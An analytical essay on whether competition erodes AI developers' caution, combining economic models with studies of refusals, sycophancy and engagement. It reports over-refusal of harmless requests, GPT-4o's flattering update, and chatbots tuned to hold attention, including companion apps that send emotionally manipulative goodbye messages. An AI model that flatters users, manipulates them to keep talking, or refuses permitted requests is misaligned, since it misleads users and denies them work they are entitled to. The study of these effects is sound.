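A developer that cannot lower its price has no easy way to compensate customers for a trait they dislike. Dewatripont and Tirole mention taxis, notaries and doctors whose fees a regulator sets. If all suppliers are alike and every customer buys from one of them, the level of the trait satisfies

(αW′(a) − c′(a)) / φ′(a) = ηL

where η is the elasticity of demand and L is the Lerner index, the markup as a share of the price. Firms that can choose their prices set L equal to 1/η, which makes the right side 1 and gives back the irrelevance result. When the price is fixed, L can't fall as η rises.

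Suppose a $20 subscription costs $10 to supply, so that L is 0.5, and caution doesn't affect costs. If the elasticity is 2, ηL is 1, and the owner keeps adding caution as long as each step is worth at least as much to the owner as it takes from the customer. If competition raises the elasticity to 4 while the price stays at $20, ηL is 2, and each step must be worth at least twice as much as it takes away. The developer still loses $10 for each customer who leaves, but twice as many leave. A higher fixed price usually reduces the trait too, because the developer loses more when a customer leaves. If customers like the trait, tougher competition increases it, because developers that can't change the price can attract customers only by offering more of the trait.

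When prices are fixed, the same market can also settle on either keeping the trait or dropping it. Dewatripont and Tirole describe two firms whose products differ only in the trait. At a price of $20 and a cost of $10, a firm that drops the trait while the other keeps it wins the whole market and earns an extra $5 per potential customer. If both owners value the trait at more than $5 a customer, neither wants to drop it first. But once both have dropped it, an owner who restores it alone loses every customer and changes nothing, so the lower standard can also last.

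A free chatbot seems to fit the fixed-price case, because its price is already zero and a developer can hardly pay people to use it. This is an inference from the model. Many people in Zou's survey used free chatbots.

The Lerner index is undefined at a price of zero, but ηL is equal to the share of customers who leave for each extra dollar of handicap, multiplied by the markup. For a free product, we can take the markup to be what the developer expects to earn from a user through advertising or a later upgrade, minus the cost of serving that user. Suppose the markup is $5 a month and each extra dollar of handicap drives away 20% of users. Then ηL is 1, as it would be with flexible prices. If competition raises the 20% to 40% and nothing else changes, ηL rises to 2, and an owner who previously cared just enough to keep the trait will now drop some of it.

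But the markup on free users might not stay the same. If competition also reduced what advertisers pay, the two effects would again cancel, at least partly. Some free users may never earn the developer anything, so it would lose no revenue by annoying them. An assistant that holds shorter conversations would also show fewer advertisements, but that loss is part of c′(a) and would exist even without rivals.

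A developer can also compensate free users with higher message limits or a faster model. If each dollar of extra value to the user costs the developer $1.50 to provide, the condition becomes αW′ = c′ + 1.5φ′. Competition again has no effect on the choice, though the developer chooses less caution than it would if it could cut its price. If each additional dollar of value costs more to provide than the last, competition would weaken the trait again, because developers facing competition would already have made the cheaper improvements.

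### Owners at the break-even limit

A developer that is free to set its own price can cut it only so far before it fails to cover its fixed costs. Among the four developers from earlier, with μ at 4 and fixed costs of $0.50 a month per potential customer, one owner adopts a trait with a $2 handicap. She values the trait at $3 a month for each customer who uses her assistant instead of a rival's, so she charges less than the most profitable price to attract more customers. If rivals' prices don't change, her best markup is $2.60, which gives her a 28.6% share and a gross profit of $0.74, enough to cover her fixed costs. The most profitable price would bring in $0.90 but reach only 18.4% of customers. Dewatripont and Tirole find a similar pattern in a different demand model, in which ethical suppliers can have larger market shares than their rivals when there are few of them.

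If μ is 2, the same owner would want to charge about five cents less than it costs to serve a customer. She can't do this for long without outside money, but the irrelevance result depends on her being able to set whatever price she prefers.

Dewatripont and Tirole therefore add the requirement that each supplier's price at least cover its unit cost. Where customers dislike the trait, the owners who care least about it still earn a markup and behave as the irrelevance result predicts. Those who care most may have to sell at cost, and they then behave like nonprofits, offering more of the trait than the others but less than they would like. As customers become more willing to switch, a supplier loses most of its market over even a small difference in net price, so all suppliers end up offering only as much of the trait as the least ethical one would choose. If a market contains only nonprofits,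 all of them can choose the best level for society, but under intense competition a single for-profit entrant forces them all down to the level it chooses.

Even the least ethical supplier may provide some of the trait, because workers might accept lower pay, and investors lower returns, to be associated with a more ethical firm. The trait then reduces the firm's costs, and competition doesn't take that saving away. For an AI developer, this suggests that researchers who care about caution could protect it better than an owner with the same convictions, but only if they actually accept lower pay to work at a cautious company.

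Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, think that this exception deserves more weight than Dewatripont and Tirole give it. They relate it to William Baumol's argument of 1991 that prosocial spending by a firm is commercially equivalent to waste. In a perfectly competitive market, a rival that avoids the waste can charge less, so only a firm with market power can keep up such spending. With a break-even constraint, the condition becomes

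αW′(a)/(1 + γ) − φ′(a) = c′(a)

where γ measures how tightly the constraint binds. It is zero for a firm with room to spare and grows as competition squeezes the firm, so the owner's values count for less and less. What customers are willing to pay for keeps its full weight.

They illustrate this with two firms whose customers like the trait. One owner cares only about profit and chooses a level of 1, which is what customers will pay for. The other also cares about ethics and chooses 1.75. At first, tougher competition changes neither choice. But once the parameter for how different the products seem to customers falls below 5.28, the second firm reaches its break-even limit. Its level drops to 1.57 when the parameter is 3, to 1.34 when it is 1 and to 1.11 when it is 0.1. At 1, the firm keeps less than half of the 0.75 that its owner's values had added. It stays in business throughout, so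 counting only bankruptcies would miss the effect.

These models compare the price with the cost of serving a customer. An AI developer must also pay for training, so it reaches the limit of the caution it can afford while its price is still well above that cost. A developer that is already losing money may be at that limit. If so, tougher competition would reduce its caution even if its owners cared about it as much as ever. But a loss alone doesn't prove this, because investors who share the owners' values or expect large profits later may be willing to pay for more caution.

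### Traits that customers cannot see

Customers notice when an assistant refuses their own requests, but they can't easily tell how well it resists misuse by others. Dewatripont and Tirole consider a trait that becomes public only with probability x. The supplier then counts only a fraction x of the customers' reaction, so φ′ becomes xφ′, and competition remains irrelevant.

Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume instead that customers know only the average for the industry. They point to cases such as Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which one firm's misconduct cast doubt on a whole sector. With n firms, the condition is

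αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)/n

When one of four developers becomes more cautious, the industry average moves by only a quarter of that developer's change, so it receives a quarter of the reward or punishment. If customers value the trait, more competitors mean less of it, because each developer pays the full cost and shares the benefit with its rivals. Adding competitors increases a trait that customers dislike, because an owner can act on conscience while the rest of the industry shares the blame.

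The number of firms matters less if customers judge the industry by the products that most people use. Baland and Ferroni note that each firm then affects the average in proportion to its sales, so a developer with 58% of the market would feel 58% of the customers' reaction. Collusion between the firms doesn't change the result, because customers still can't tell which firm is more ethical, but owning stakes in one another does. If each of four firms counts a fifth of its rivals' profits as its own, it takes account of 40% of the reaction instead of 25%.

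Customers may also know and care about a trait without paying for it. Ponthière and Stevens cite a German study of farm animal welfare in which a fair number of people expressed concern for the animals but would not pay more to help them. In their model, customers act on only a fraction of their concern when they buy. Firms then provide less of the trait than customers would want on reflection, but the shortfall is the same at every level of competition.

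Thanassoulis studies misconduct that firms hide until customers have already chosen a supplier. An AI developer that advertised thorough safety testing and then quietly did less would be an example. His own examples come from finance and include the misselling of British payment protection insurance, in a market of 6,619 firms, and misconduct in setting the LIBOR interest rate, which was set by between 7 and 18 banks. The number of firms in a market is evidently a poor predictor of misconduct.

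In Thanassoulis's model, a regulator may catch the firm and take part of its profit, and is more likely to do so the worse the misconduct. If a new firm takes some of an owner's customers and prices stay the same, her gain from misconduct, her guilt and her expected penalty all shrink in proportion, so an owner who weighs consequences has no reason to behave differently, much as in the irrelevance result. But prices usually change after entry. In what he calls a mass market, they fall, so firms have less profit to lose and misconduct increases. In a niche market, firms give up on the customers who are leaving and charge the loyal ones more, so they have more profit to lose and behave better.

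We can tell a niche market from a mass market by how much a firm raises its price when its own costs rise. In a niche market it raises its price by more than the increase in cost, and in a mass market by less. The logit market of the last section is a mass market by this test, because a developer with a quarter of the customers would pass on only about 75 cents of each extra dollar of cost. If the market for AI assistants resembles it, competition would encourage this kind of hidden misconduct.

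Some misconduct also repels people immediately, however many victims it has. Thanassoulis conjectures that money laundering is like this and misselling is not. People engage in this kind of misconduct only if it earns enough to outweigh a fixed amount of guilt. In a market of many small firms it never does, so all of them stay honest, while an oligopoly can settle into either honesty or widespread misconduct.

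Fines that take a share of profit would do little to deter an AI developer that makes almost nothing on each customer. But Thanassoulis also allows for other penalties, such as a chief executive losing a well-paid job. The executives of a loss-making developer could therefore still have a lot to lose if investors valued the company highly.

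## What happened in other industries when competition rose

In the last section's models, the effect of competition on a costly trait depends on whether customers like the trait and whether firms can change their prices. Economists have studied how firms behaved in several industries where competition increased, or where some firms had more rivals than others. None of these industries sells anything much like an AI system, but they differ in what customers wanted and who set the prices.

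### Customers who want leniency

Most American states that require emissions tests for cars leave the testing to private garages. The driver wants to pass, and the harm from a dirty car falls mainly on other people. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state sets the fee, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on the price of the test, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage that loses a driver also loses repair work worth far more than the fee.

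Each additional testing station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a car's chance of passing, after allowing for its make, model, age, mileage and neighborhood, or roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The pattern looks like cheating. The rise was about 0.25 points for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and close to zero for newer cars, because the rules for the older cars make it easier for a mechanic to erase a fault before the test. The rise also disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

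Some stations test only their own organization's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of neighboring stations, which is consistent with competition explaining the leniency elsewhere. But their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbor, which suggests that crowded areas differ in ways the controls missed. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results don't prove causation.

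They also conclude that new garages lead a "race to the bottom." New garages did respond more strongly to each rival, but a new garage with no neighbors had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than an established one. By their estimates, it would take more than four neighbors to close that gap, and the average number was 1.6.

The total effect was small. If no station had had a neighbor within 0.2 miles, there would have been at least 39,000 more failed tests over the four years, about 2% of all recorded failures. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed by fraud, though under an older test that was easier to cheat. Much of the leniency probably doesn't depend on having a rival that close, although stations without one still compete with others farther away.

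Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn of the agencies that rate bonds. The companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings and want high ones. When a third agency entered the market, ratings rose and became less accurate.

Carmakers set their own prices, but competition seems to have encouraged them to cheat too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used emissions data from cars on the road, which are harder for a carmaker to falsify than laboratory results. The researchers found that cheating was more common where competition was fiercer, as measured by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose instead.

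Car buyers can't see emissions, so this case is more like the hidden misconduct that Thanassoulis expects competition to encourage in mass markets than like a garage doing a driver a favor. But a carmaker with a small market share may have less money to develop clean engines, so competition might not be the cause.

### Owners' tastes after banks lost their protection

Bank customers presumably cared little whether their bank favored men in setting wages, so any such favoritism reflected the tastes of the people running the bank. This makes banking a useful test of Gary Becker's claim that competition makes it harder for owners to act on their tastes.

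Until the 1970s, only twelve states let banks open branches freely statewide. The others lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) used these differences in timing to compare wages in banking with wages in other industries, before and after deregulation. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by only 3%. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999), an earlier account of the same research, reports that women's share of managerial jobs rose by about four percentage points. Banks' share of each state's workforce didn't fall significantly, so lower demand for bank workers probably doesn't explain the change in wages.

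Black and Strahan infer that protected banks had shared their rents with employees, and disproportionately with men. Becker's theory predicts this, but other explanations are possible. The wage gap narrowed mainly because men's pay fell, and men may have received more of the rents simply because they held jobs with more bargaining power. The wage data come from a survey of individuals that doesn't follow particular banks, so we can't tell whether biased managers changed their practices or their banks lost business to competitors.

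Banks could change their prices, and deregulation pushed those prices down. If managers had valued favoring men at a constant rate, then under the irrelevance result competition would not have changed how much they favored men, provided the banks could cover their costs. The results fit better with Shleifer's account, in which owners spend less on what they like as their incomes fall. They also fit a market in which some banks had reached their break-even limit. Either explanation would be a bad sign for an AI developer that funds its caution from rents.

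A second study, by Black and Elizabeth Brainerd, compared manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1994. When imports' market share rose by ten percentage points, the wage gap between similar men and women shrank by about 6.6% more in concentrated industries than in already competitive ones. The result held after they accounted for the decline of trade unions, whose benefits had gone mostly to men. Black notes that trade as a whole still lowered women's relative wages, and the fall in discrimination offset only part of that effect.

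### Customers who want care

Competition had a better effect in American manufacturing, where it improved firms' social performance. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied 34 large tariff cuts in the 1990s, which lowered the average tariff from 2.6% to 1.3%. Flammer paired each of 254 firms in the affected industries with a similar firm in an industry whose tariff had not been cut sharply, then compared how their social performance changed over the next three years.

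Flammer counted the "strengths" that KLD, a company that rates firms for investors, gives a firm for things like good products, family-friendly working hours and gifts to charity. The firms averaged about 1.75 strengths before the cuts, and those facing more foreign competition gained 0.3 to 0.4 more than the firms they were paired with, an increase of 18% to 23%. Flammer's explanation is that American firms couldn't match the costs of foreign rivals, so they competed through their relations with local customers and workers.

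The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Firms that sold to consumers gained about 0.56 strengths, and firms that sold to other businesses gained about 0.25. Strengths that benefited employees rose by 0.17, those that benefited customers by 0.13 and those that benefited the environment by 0.06, while those that benefited society at large didn't rise. But Flammer points out that the evidence on motives is only suggestive, since the firms that sold to consumers may also have faced the cheapest foreign rivals.

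A larger problem is that Flammer's measure omits the "concerns" KLD also lists, such as harmful practices. Flammer leaves them out because earlier research had found that subtracting them from strengths doesn't produce a valid score. A firm could therefore improve its score by adding a child-care program while continuing to do just as much harm. Xu and Wu (2022) found that competition from Chinese imports also improved American firms' ratings, mainly because firms did more good things. Refusing a dangerous request is different because the developer gives up business to avoid doing harm.

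Fernández-Kranz and Santaló (2010), in *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue*, measured harm as well as social ratings. They found that firms in more competitive industries polluted less and earned better ratings. However, concentrated industries may include more heavy industry, which would pollute more under any market structure. Flammer criticizes this kind of evidence more broadly, because managers who think about the long term may prefer industries with little competition, and firms may use good works to keep rivals out. In a working-paper version, Fernandez and Santaló (2008) estimated that doubling competition would raise an average firm's rating by between 184% and 800%, a range so wide that the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

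They also found that ratings varied more among firms in the same industry when competition was stronger. Some firms may have used good conduct to stand out while others did not compete on it. If AI developers did the same, competition could produce one very careful developer without making the average developer more careful.

Customers' values also seem to affect how firms respond to competition. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Ding, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compared firms in 48 countries from 2002 to 2015 and found that tougher competition led firms to do more for workers, suppliers and customers. The effect was stronger in countries whose social norms put more weight on values such as treating others fairly. Those norms could affect managers as well as customers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of customers' values.

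### Whether free prices protected conduct

In most of these studies, more competition went with worse conduct where customers preferred a lenient supplier and with better conduct where they valued good treatment. Customers' preferences explain the results better than whether firms could change their prices. The theory predicts that competition increases leniency when prices are fixed, as fees were at the New York garages. But conduct also changed in banking and manufacturing, where firms set their own prices and the irrelevance result predicts no change in the simplest case.

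In the fixed-price model, a higher fee should make suppliers more lenient, but even the evidence from garages is of little help in testing this. Bennett and colleagues compared stations on either side of the line between New York's two price zones and found no clear difference in how they responded to competition. The $16 gap between the fees may be too small to matter next to the roughly $1,100 in gross profit that a garage could make from a year of repairs on a single car.

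Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied firms that set their own prices and found that competition pushed them toward greener innovation. Dewatripont and Tirole argue that this doesn't contradict the irrelevance result, because in Aghion's model only customers have ethical preferences and firms innovate to get away from close rivals, so competition doesn't affect the owners' own scruples. The same argument may apply to Flammer's manufacturers, but it fits the banks less well, because the bank managers' own taste apparently weakened.

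Dewatripont and Tirole offer only thin evidence for their theory and call for more. They cite a study which found that American nonprofit hospitals facing more for-profit competition tied managers' pay and dismissals more closely to financial results. This supports their prediction that intense competition makes nonprofits imitate for-profit rivals. But the finding is about how hospitals treated their managers, and patient care may not have changed.

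They also cite a study of nursing homes, which found that short-term mortality among patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance program, rose by 10% after private equity firms bought the homes. This is evidence about owners' incentives rather than competition. Their examples from the drug industry are individual cases. They argue, for instance, that Purdue Pharma's deceptive marketing of opioids led other companies to behave worse.

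The closest to a direct test is a laboratory experiment by Björn Bartling and colleagues, in which subjects playing sellers set a price and chose between a costly clean product and a cheap polluting one. More competition didn't reduce the sellers' concern for the people the pollution would harm. But Dewatripont and Tirole classify the buyers in this experiment as ethical, so it doesn't cover the case most relevant to refusals, where customers prefer the less ethical product. None of Dewatripont and Tirole's examples tests the irrelevance result in a real market where firms set their own prices.

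### A chatbot that refuses and a model that a business relies on

The garages are the closest match for a free chatbot that refuses some requests. In both cases, the customer wants the supplier to say yes, other people may bear the harm if it does, and the supplier can't lower its price to make up for refusing. Both suppliers also hope to earn money later, the garage from repairs and the chatbot's developer from advertising or a paid upgrade. The comparison is weaker for a paid subscription, since the developer can cut its price.

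Competition might affect chatbots more than it affected garages, because a garage breaks the law if it passes a car that should fail its emissions test. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 testing licenses and suspended another 109. A developer that makes its chatbot refuse less often usually breaks no law and can even advertise the change. But a driver whose car fails faces a repair bill or another trip, while a chatbot user who gets a refusal can often rephrase the request, or ask another chatbot and still come back for everything else. If most users do that, refusals would drive away fewer customers than failed tests do. The garage study can't show which difference matters more.

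The manufacturers in Flammer's study that sold to other businesses are the closest match for AI developers selling reliability to businesses. Their customers could benefit from better products, and the manufacturers could charge more for them. These manufacturers improved as competition rose, but by less than half as much as firms selling to consumers. Reliability might improve more than that, because a business can test how often a model makes mistakes and work out what they cost, whereas it gains little from a supplier's child-care program.

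The comparison holds only for traits that benefit the buyer. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that makes fewer errors in its accounts, but much less reason to pay for one that won't help a stranger write malware. Similarly, when competition rose, the manufacturers Flammer studied did more for their employees and customers but not for society at large.

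## What caution, refusal and lower engagement cost in use

How much a trait costs a developer depends on how many customers leave or spend less because of it. The best way to measure this would be to make the assistant more cautious for a random group of paying customers, then compare their spending over the next year with everyone else's. No developer appears to have published such an experiment. Researchers have asked people what they would pay, counted votes on single answers, and tracked whether users kept talking or came back. These measures can differ a lot from what customers spend. For example, someone who votes against every refusal may still renew a subscription for years, and someone who says privacy is worth $11 a month may never have paid for it.

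### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to the current gold price. Ethical refusals made up 2.66% of all answers. They won 8% of their votes, lost 51% and tied the rest, while ordinary answers won 36% and lost 33%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of votes against ordinary answers. Technical refusals won 16% of their votes, although they also left the user without an answer. Pasch suggests that people find ethical refusals patronizing.

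Part of the penalty comes from refusing harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags prompts for content such as violence, hate or crime, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Many of these asked for things like a lighthearted joke or a way to cheat in a video game. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of their votes and lost 55%, while refusals of prompts flagged for illegal activity won 15% and lost 34%. A developer with more accurate filters would lose fewer votes and still refuse the requests it cares about refusing, but even its well-founded refusals would lose about twice as often as they won.

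How a model declines also matters. Ethical refusals one standard deviation longer than average won about nine percentage points more often. Models that expressed an ethical concern and then attempted the task anyway won 27% of their votes against ordinary answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on these limits, people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The kind of answer explained about a fifth of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's intentions explained almost none. A developer that explains its refusals and helps with the harmless part of a request can probably keep most of its limits while putting off fewer users.

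### From votes to a handicap

We can turn votes like these into a rough estimate of φ, the handicap in dollars a month. Take an invented case with round numbers. A cautious assistant refuses 2% of prompts, a permissive rival answers them all, and the two are otherwise equally good. Each wins half the votes on the other 98% of prompts. On the 2%, the cautious assistant wins 10% of the votes. Its overall win rate is

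0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.492

In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds of winning equals the difference in value divided by μ. Here that is

ln(0.492/0.508) ≈ −0.032

so φ is 0.032μ, or about $0.13 a month when μ is $4. Pasch's real figures, treated the same way, give between 9 and 16 cents, depending on whether a tie counts as half a win or drops out of the count.

If only one of the four equal developers adopted this trait and kept its price unchanged, it would lose about 2.4% of its customers. It could carry a handicap of up to $4.76. At a μ of $2, the handicap is about 6 cents, and the developer could carry up to 74 cents. The refusals that people vote against heavily seem easy to afford on average, because most users rarely encounter them.

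The calculation's weakest assumption is that a preference between two answers, measured by votes, would be just as strong when people choose which product to subscribe to. A subscriber reads hundreds of answers, so lucky and unlucky ones average out, and a small, steady difference may matter more than it does in a single vote. But habit and price make that difference matter less, because they also affect which product people pay for and play no part in a blind comparison.

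The value of μ is also uncertain. In Zou's choice experiment, an extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. For two equally attractive plans, this effect is 1/(4μ) in a logit model, so μ would be about $25. The refusal handicap would then be about 80 cents, though the handicap a developer could carry would also rise. People ignore a hypothetical price more easily than a real one, so $25 is probably too high. The loss of 2.4% of customers doesn't depend on μ, because the votes determine the ratio of φ to μ.

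### The users who meet the refusals

The calculation uses the same refusal rate, 2% of prompts, for every user. In practice, most people will get almost no refusals and a few will get them constantly. The table varies only this rate and keeps the other invented figures the same.

| Share of prompts refused | Win rate | Handicap at μ = $4 | Such customers lost at an unchanged price |
|---|---|---|---|
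| 2% | 49.2% | $0.13 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 46% | $0.64 | 12% |
| 40% | 34% | $2.65 | 41% |
| 100% | 10% | $8.79 | 86% |

Suppose that 5% of customers are security researchers, and that the assistant refuses 40% of their prompts and none of anyone else's. If everyone sends the same number of prompts, refusals still make up 2% of the total. The developer loses 41% of the researchers, or about 2% of all its customers, which is close to the loss predicted from the average.

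But a researcher who can't finish a job because the assistant declines two steps in five may stop using it altogether. If such researchers are 5% of customers and each brings in ten times the markup of an ordinary customer, the developer loses about a third of its gross profit when they all leave, even though the other 95% never notice the trait. At a μ of $4, gross profit would fall from $1.33 to about $0.87 per potential customer, still above fixed costs of $0.50. At a μ of $2, it would fall from $0.67 to about $0.44, and the developer would eventually fail because it could no longer cover those costs.

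Professional buyers may also mistake caution for incompetence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates AI agents for security work, partly on a set of challenges called Cybench. When the software detects a refusal, it ends the attempt, which counts the same as any other failure. The evaluation reports refusals separately, but a security team that looked only at the success rate couldn't tell whether an agent had refused a task or been unable to do it.

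These customers can switch to models that refuse less. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse, with higher scores generally meaning fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored 57 in its reasoning mode and xAI's Grok 4 scored 51, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scored 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11. The developer of Hermes 4 built the test and had an interest in the result. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored lowest, at about 5, so open-weight models aren't necessarily permissive as released.

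Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Their estimates suggest that caution reduces proprietary developers' share mainly on those prompts.

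### Whether people leave after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, also measured whether users sent another message after a refusal. The study used two large public collections of conversations with 15 models to compare people who met a refusal with people who got an answer to a nearly identical prompt. This comparison is possible because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers the same one.

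Kireyev could measure the effect of a refusal precisely for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample selected for risky prompts, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

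Simply comparing refused and unrefused users would have given badly wrong results in some cases. For Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, the raw gap between them was 21 points, but it shrank to 3 once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever answer they get. A similar hidden factor could still distort the adjusted figures, but in six of the 13 cases it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result.

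Users of GPT-3.5 in the risky sample seemed to send more messages after a refusal, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. About 41% of their follow-ups were blank messages that made the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the original request. A developer that judged its refusals by counting messages would mistake these repeated attempts for enjoyment.

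Ending a conversation early also doesn't mean cancelling a subscription. If a chatbot refused 2% of opening requests and each refusal had the effect measured for GPT-4o in ordinary traffic, about 15 conversations in 10,000 would end early. Some of those users may not return. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single unproductive exchange. But that figure doesn't show that the exchange caused users to leave, and Kireyev's own data come from free services popular with enthusiasts and testers.

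The method works worst for the most cautious models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and refused many of them so predictably that Kireyev had too few answered prompts to compare them with. The developers with the most to learn about how refusals affect use may therefore be unable to measure it from their logs.

### Less flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that unintentionally made ChatGPT more flattering. It praised users too readily, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

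Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing them with users who kept the old one. Those who got the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The test suggests that less flattery is a handicap, at least over the length of a test. OpenAI may have withdrawn the update to protect its users, even if that meant losing some usage, or because it expected flattery to drive them away later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time, which is consistent with either motive. Neither account gives figures for retention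 or revenue.

OpenAI could probably have absorbed a loss from the choice anyway, given ChatGPT's lead over its rivals. It later promised to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B tests looked good. That promise committed the company to accepting some loss, though nobody outside it knows how much.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also points out that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Letting people choose a more flattering assistant would reduce the competitive disadvantage of a less flattering default, but the people who most disliked that default would opt out of it.

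In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested flattery in two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, participants read about a quarrel in which most people would think the user was wrong, followed by an AI's answer that either took the user's side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

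Participants also became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends. In the live conversations, they rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right with the flattering chatbot, and 10% lower on willingness to make amends. Part of the harm therefore falls on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't the developer's customer. Dewatripont and Tirole expect customers to prefer the less ethical product in this kind of case.

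The 9% is a difference in ratings after one conversation, so it doesn't mean that a franker assistant would lose 9% of its customers. Participants faced no price and had no rival chatbot to compare with the one they used. Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. A developer that stopped flattering its users would give up something all its main rivals offered.

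*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a price. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. Two of the models had extra training on people's preferences, and participants would pay 33 and 43 cents a week more for these than for the same model without it. This training had made the models 0.50 points more sycophantic and 0.63 points more inclined to act like a friend, on ten-point scales. It had also made their answers longer and more specific.

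Kirk and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to people's 0-to-100 ratings of the models. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, compared with 1.11 for friendliness and 4.88 for specificity. If bids rose in proportion to ratings, the added sycophancy accounted for about 37 cents a month of the extra money and the added friendliness for about 23 cents. Most of the extra money was for other improvements, which a developer could keep.

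A developer could easily withstand a handicap of 60 cents if μ were $4, but if μ were $2, that handicap would be close to the most it could withstand. The 60-cent figure is rough because the bids were hypothetical and the traits weren't varied separately. It also covers only a small change in behavior, and an assistant much franker than its rivals would presumably face a larger handicap.

Participants' bids for the models poorly matched how they used them. They bid more for the model trained on everyone's pooled preferences than for the untrained one, but they didn't write more to it or turn to it first more often.

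### Holding users' attention less

The largest measured effects come from companies that tried to hold users' attention. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests at Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot platform. The researchers trained a scoring model on signs of engagement in users' conversations and had the chatbot discard low-scoring replies. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

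A developer that refused to do this would keep about 23% fewer users than a rival that did. If those users were customers in the logit market, the handicap would be μ·ln(1.3). At a μ of $4, that is about $1.05 a month, eight times the handicap in the refusal example. At a μ of $2, it is about 52 cents of the 74 cents that the developer can bear.

This estimate is probably too high for a modern assistant. Chai used GPT-J 6B, a small model that must have produced many poor replies, and filtering out dull or incoherent replies makes a chatbot better as well as harder to stop using. A developer could improve the replies without making the chatbot harder to stop using.

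Longer conversations also cost more to supply. If they raise the cost of serving the $20 subscription by 70%, from $10 to $17, the markup falls from $10 to $3. Even with 30% more subscribers, the developer would earn only $3.90 for every $10 it earned before. A free chatbot that shows an advertisement every few messages might profit from both the longer conversations and the additional users. Lower engagement could therefore cost an advertising business a lot of money but save money for one that charges a flat fee, particularly if the fee covers unlimited use.

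Some techniques hold users' attention without improving the answers. Kireyev describes work by De Freitas and colleagues on popular companion apps, some of which respond to a goodbye with an emotionally manipulative message. In their experiments, these messages kept people talking after they had tried to leave. The extra minutes would look like success in a company's usage figures, but a customer who notices the trick might be more likely to cancel.

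Not everyone who tries a companion chatbot keeps using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to use a chatbot daily and others to play word games. In a later survey, answered by 65 people from each group, 14 of the chatbot users had gone back to the chatbot after the study ended, while 40 of the game players had gone back to the games. Unlike most of Chai's users, these participants had not sought out a companion. Making a chatbot less engaging might lose few customers among people like them, since most didn't return to it anyway.

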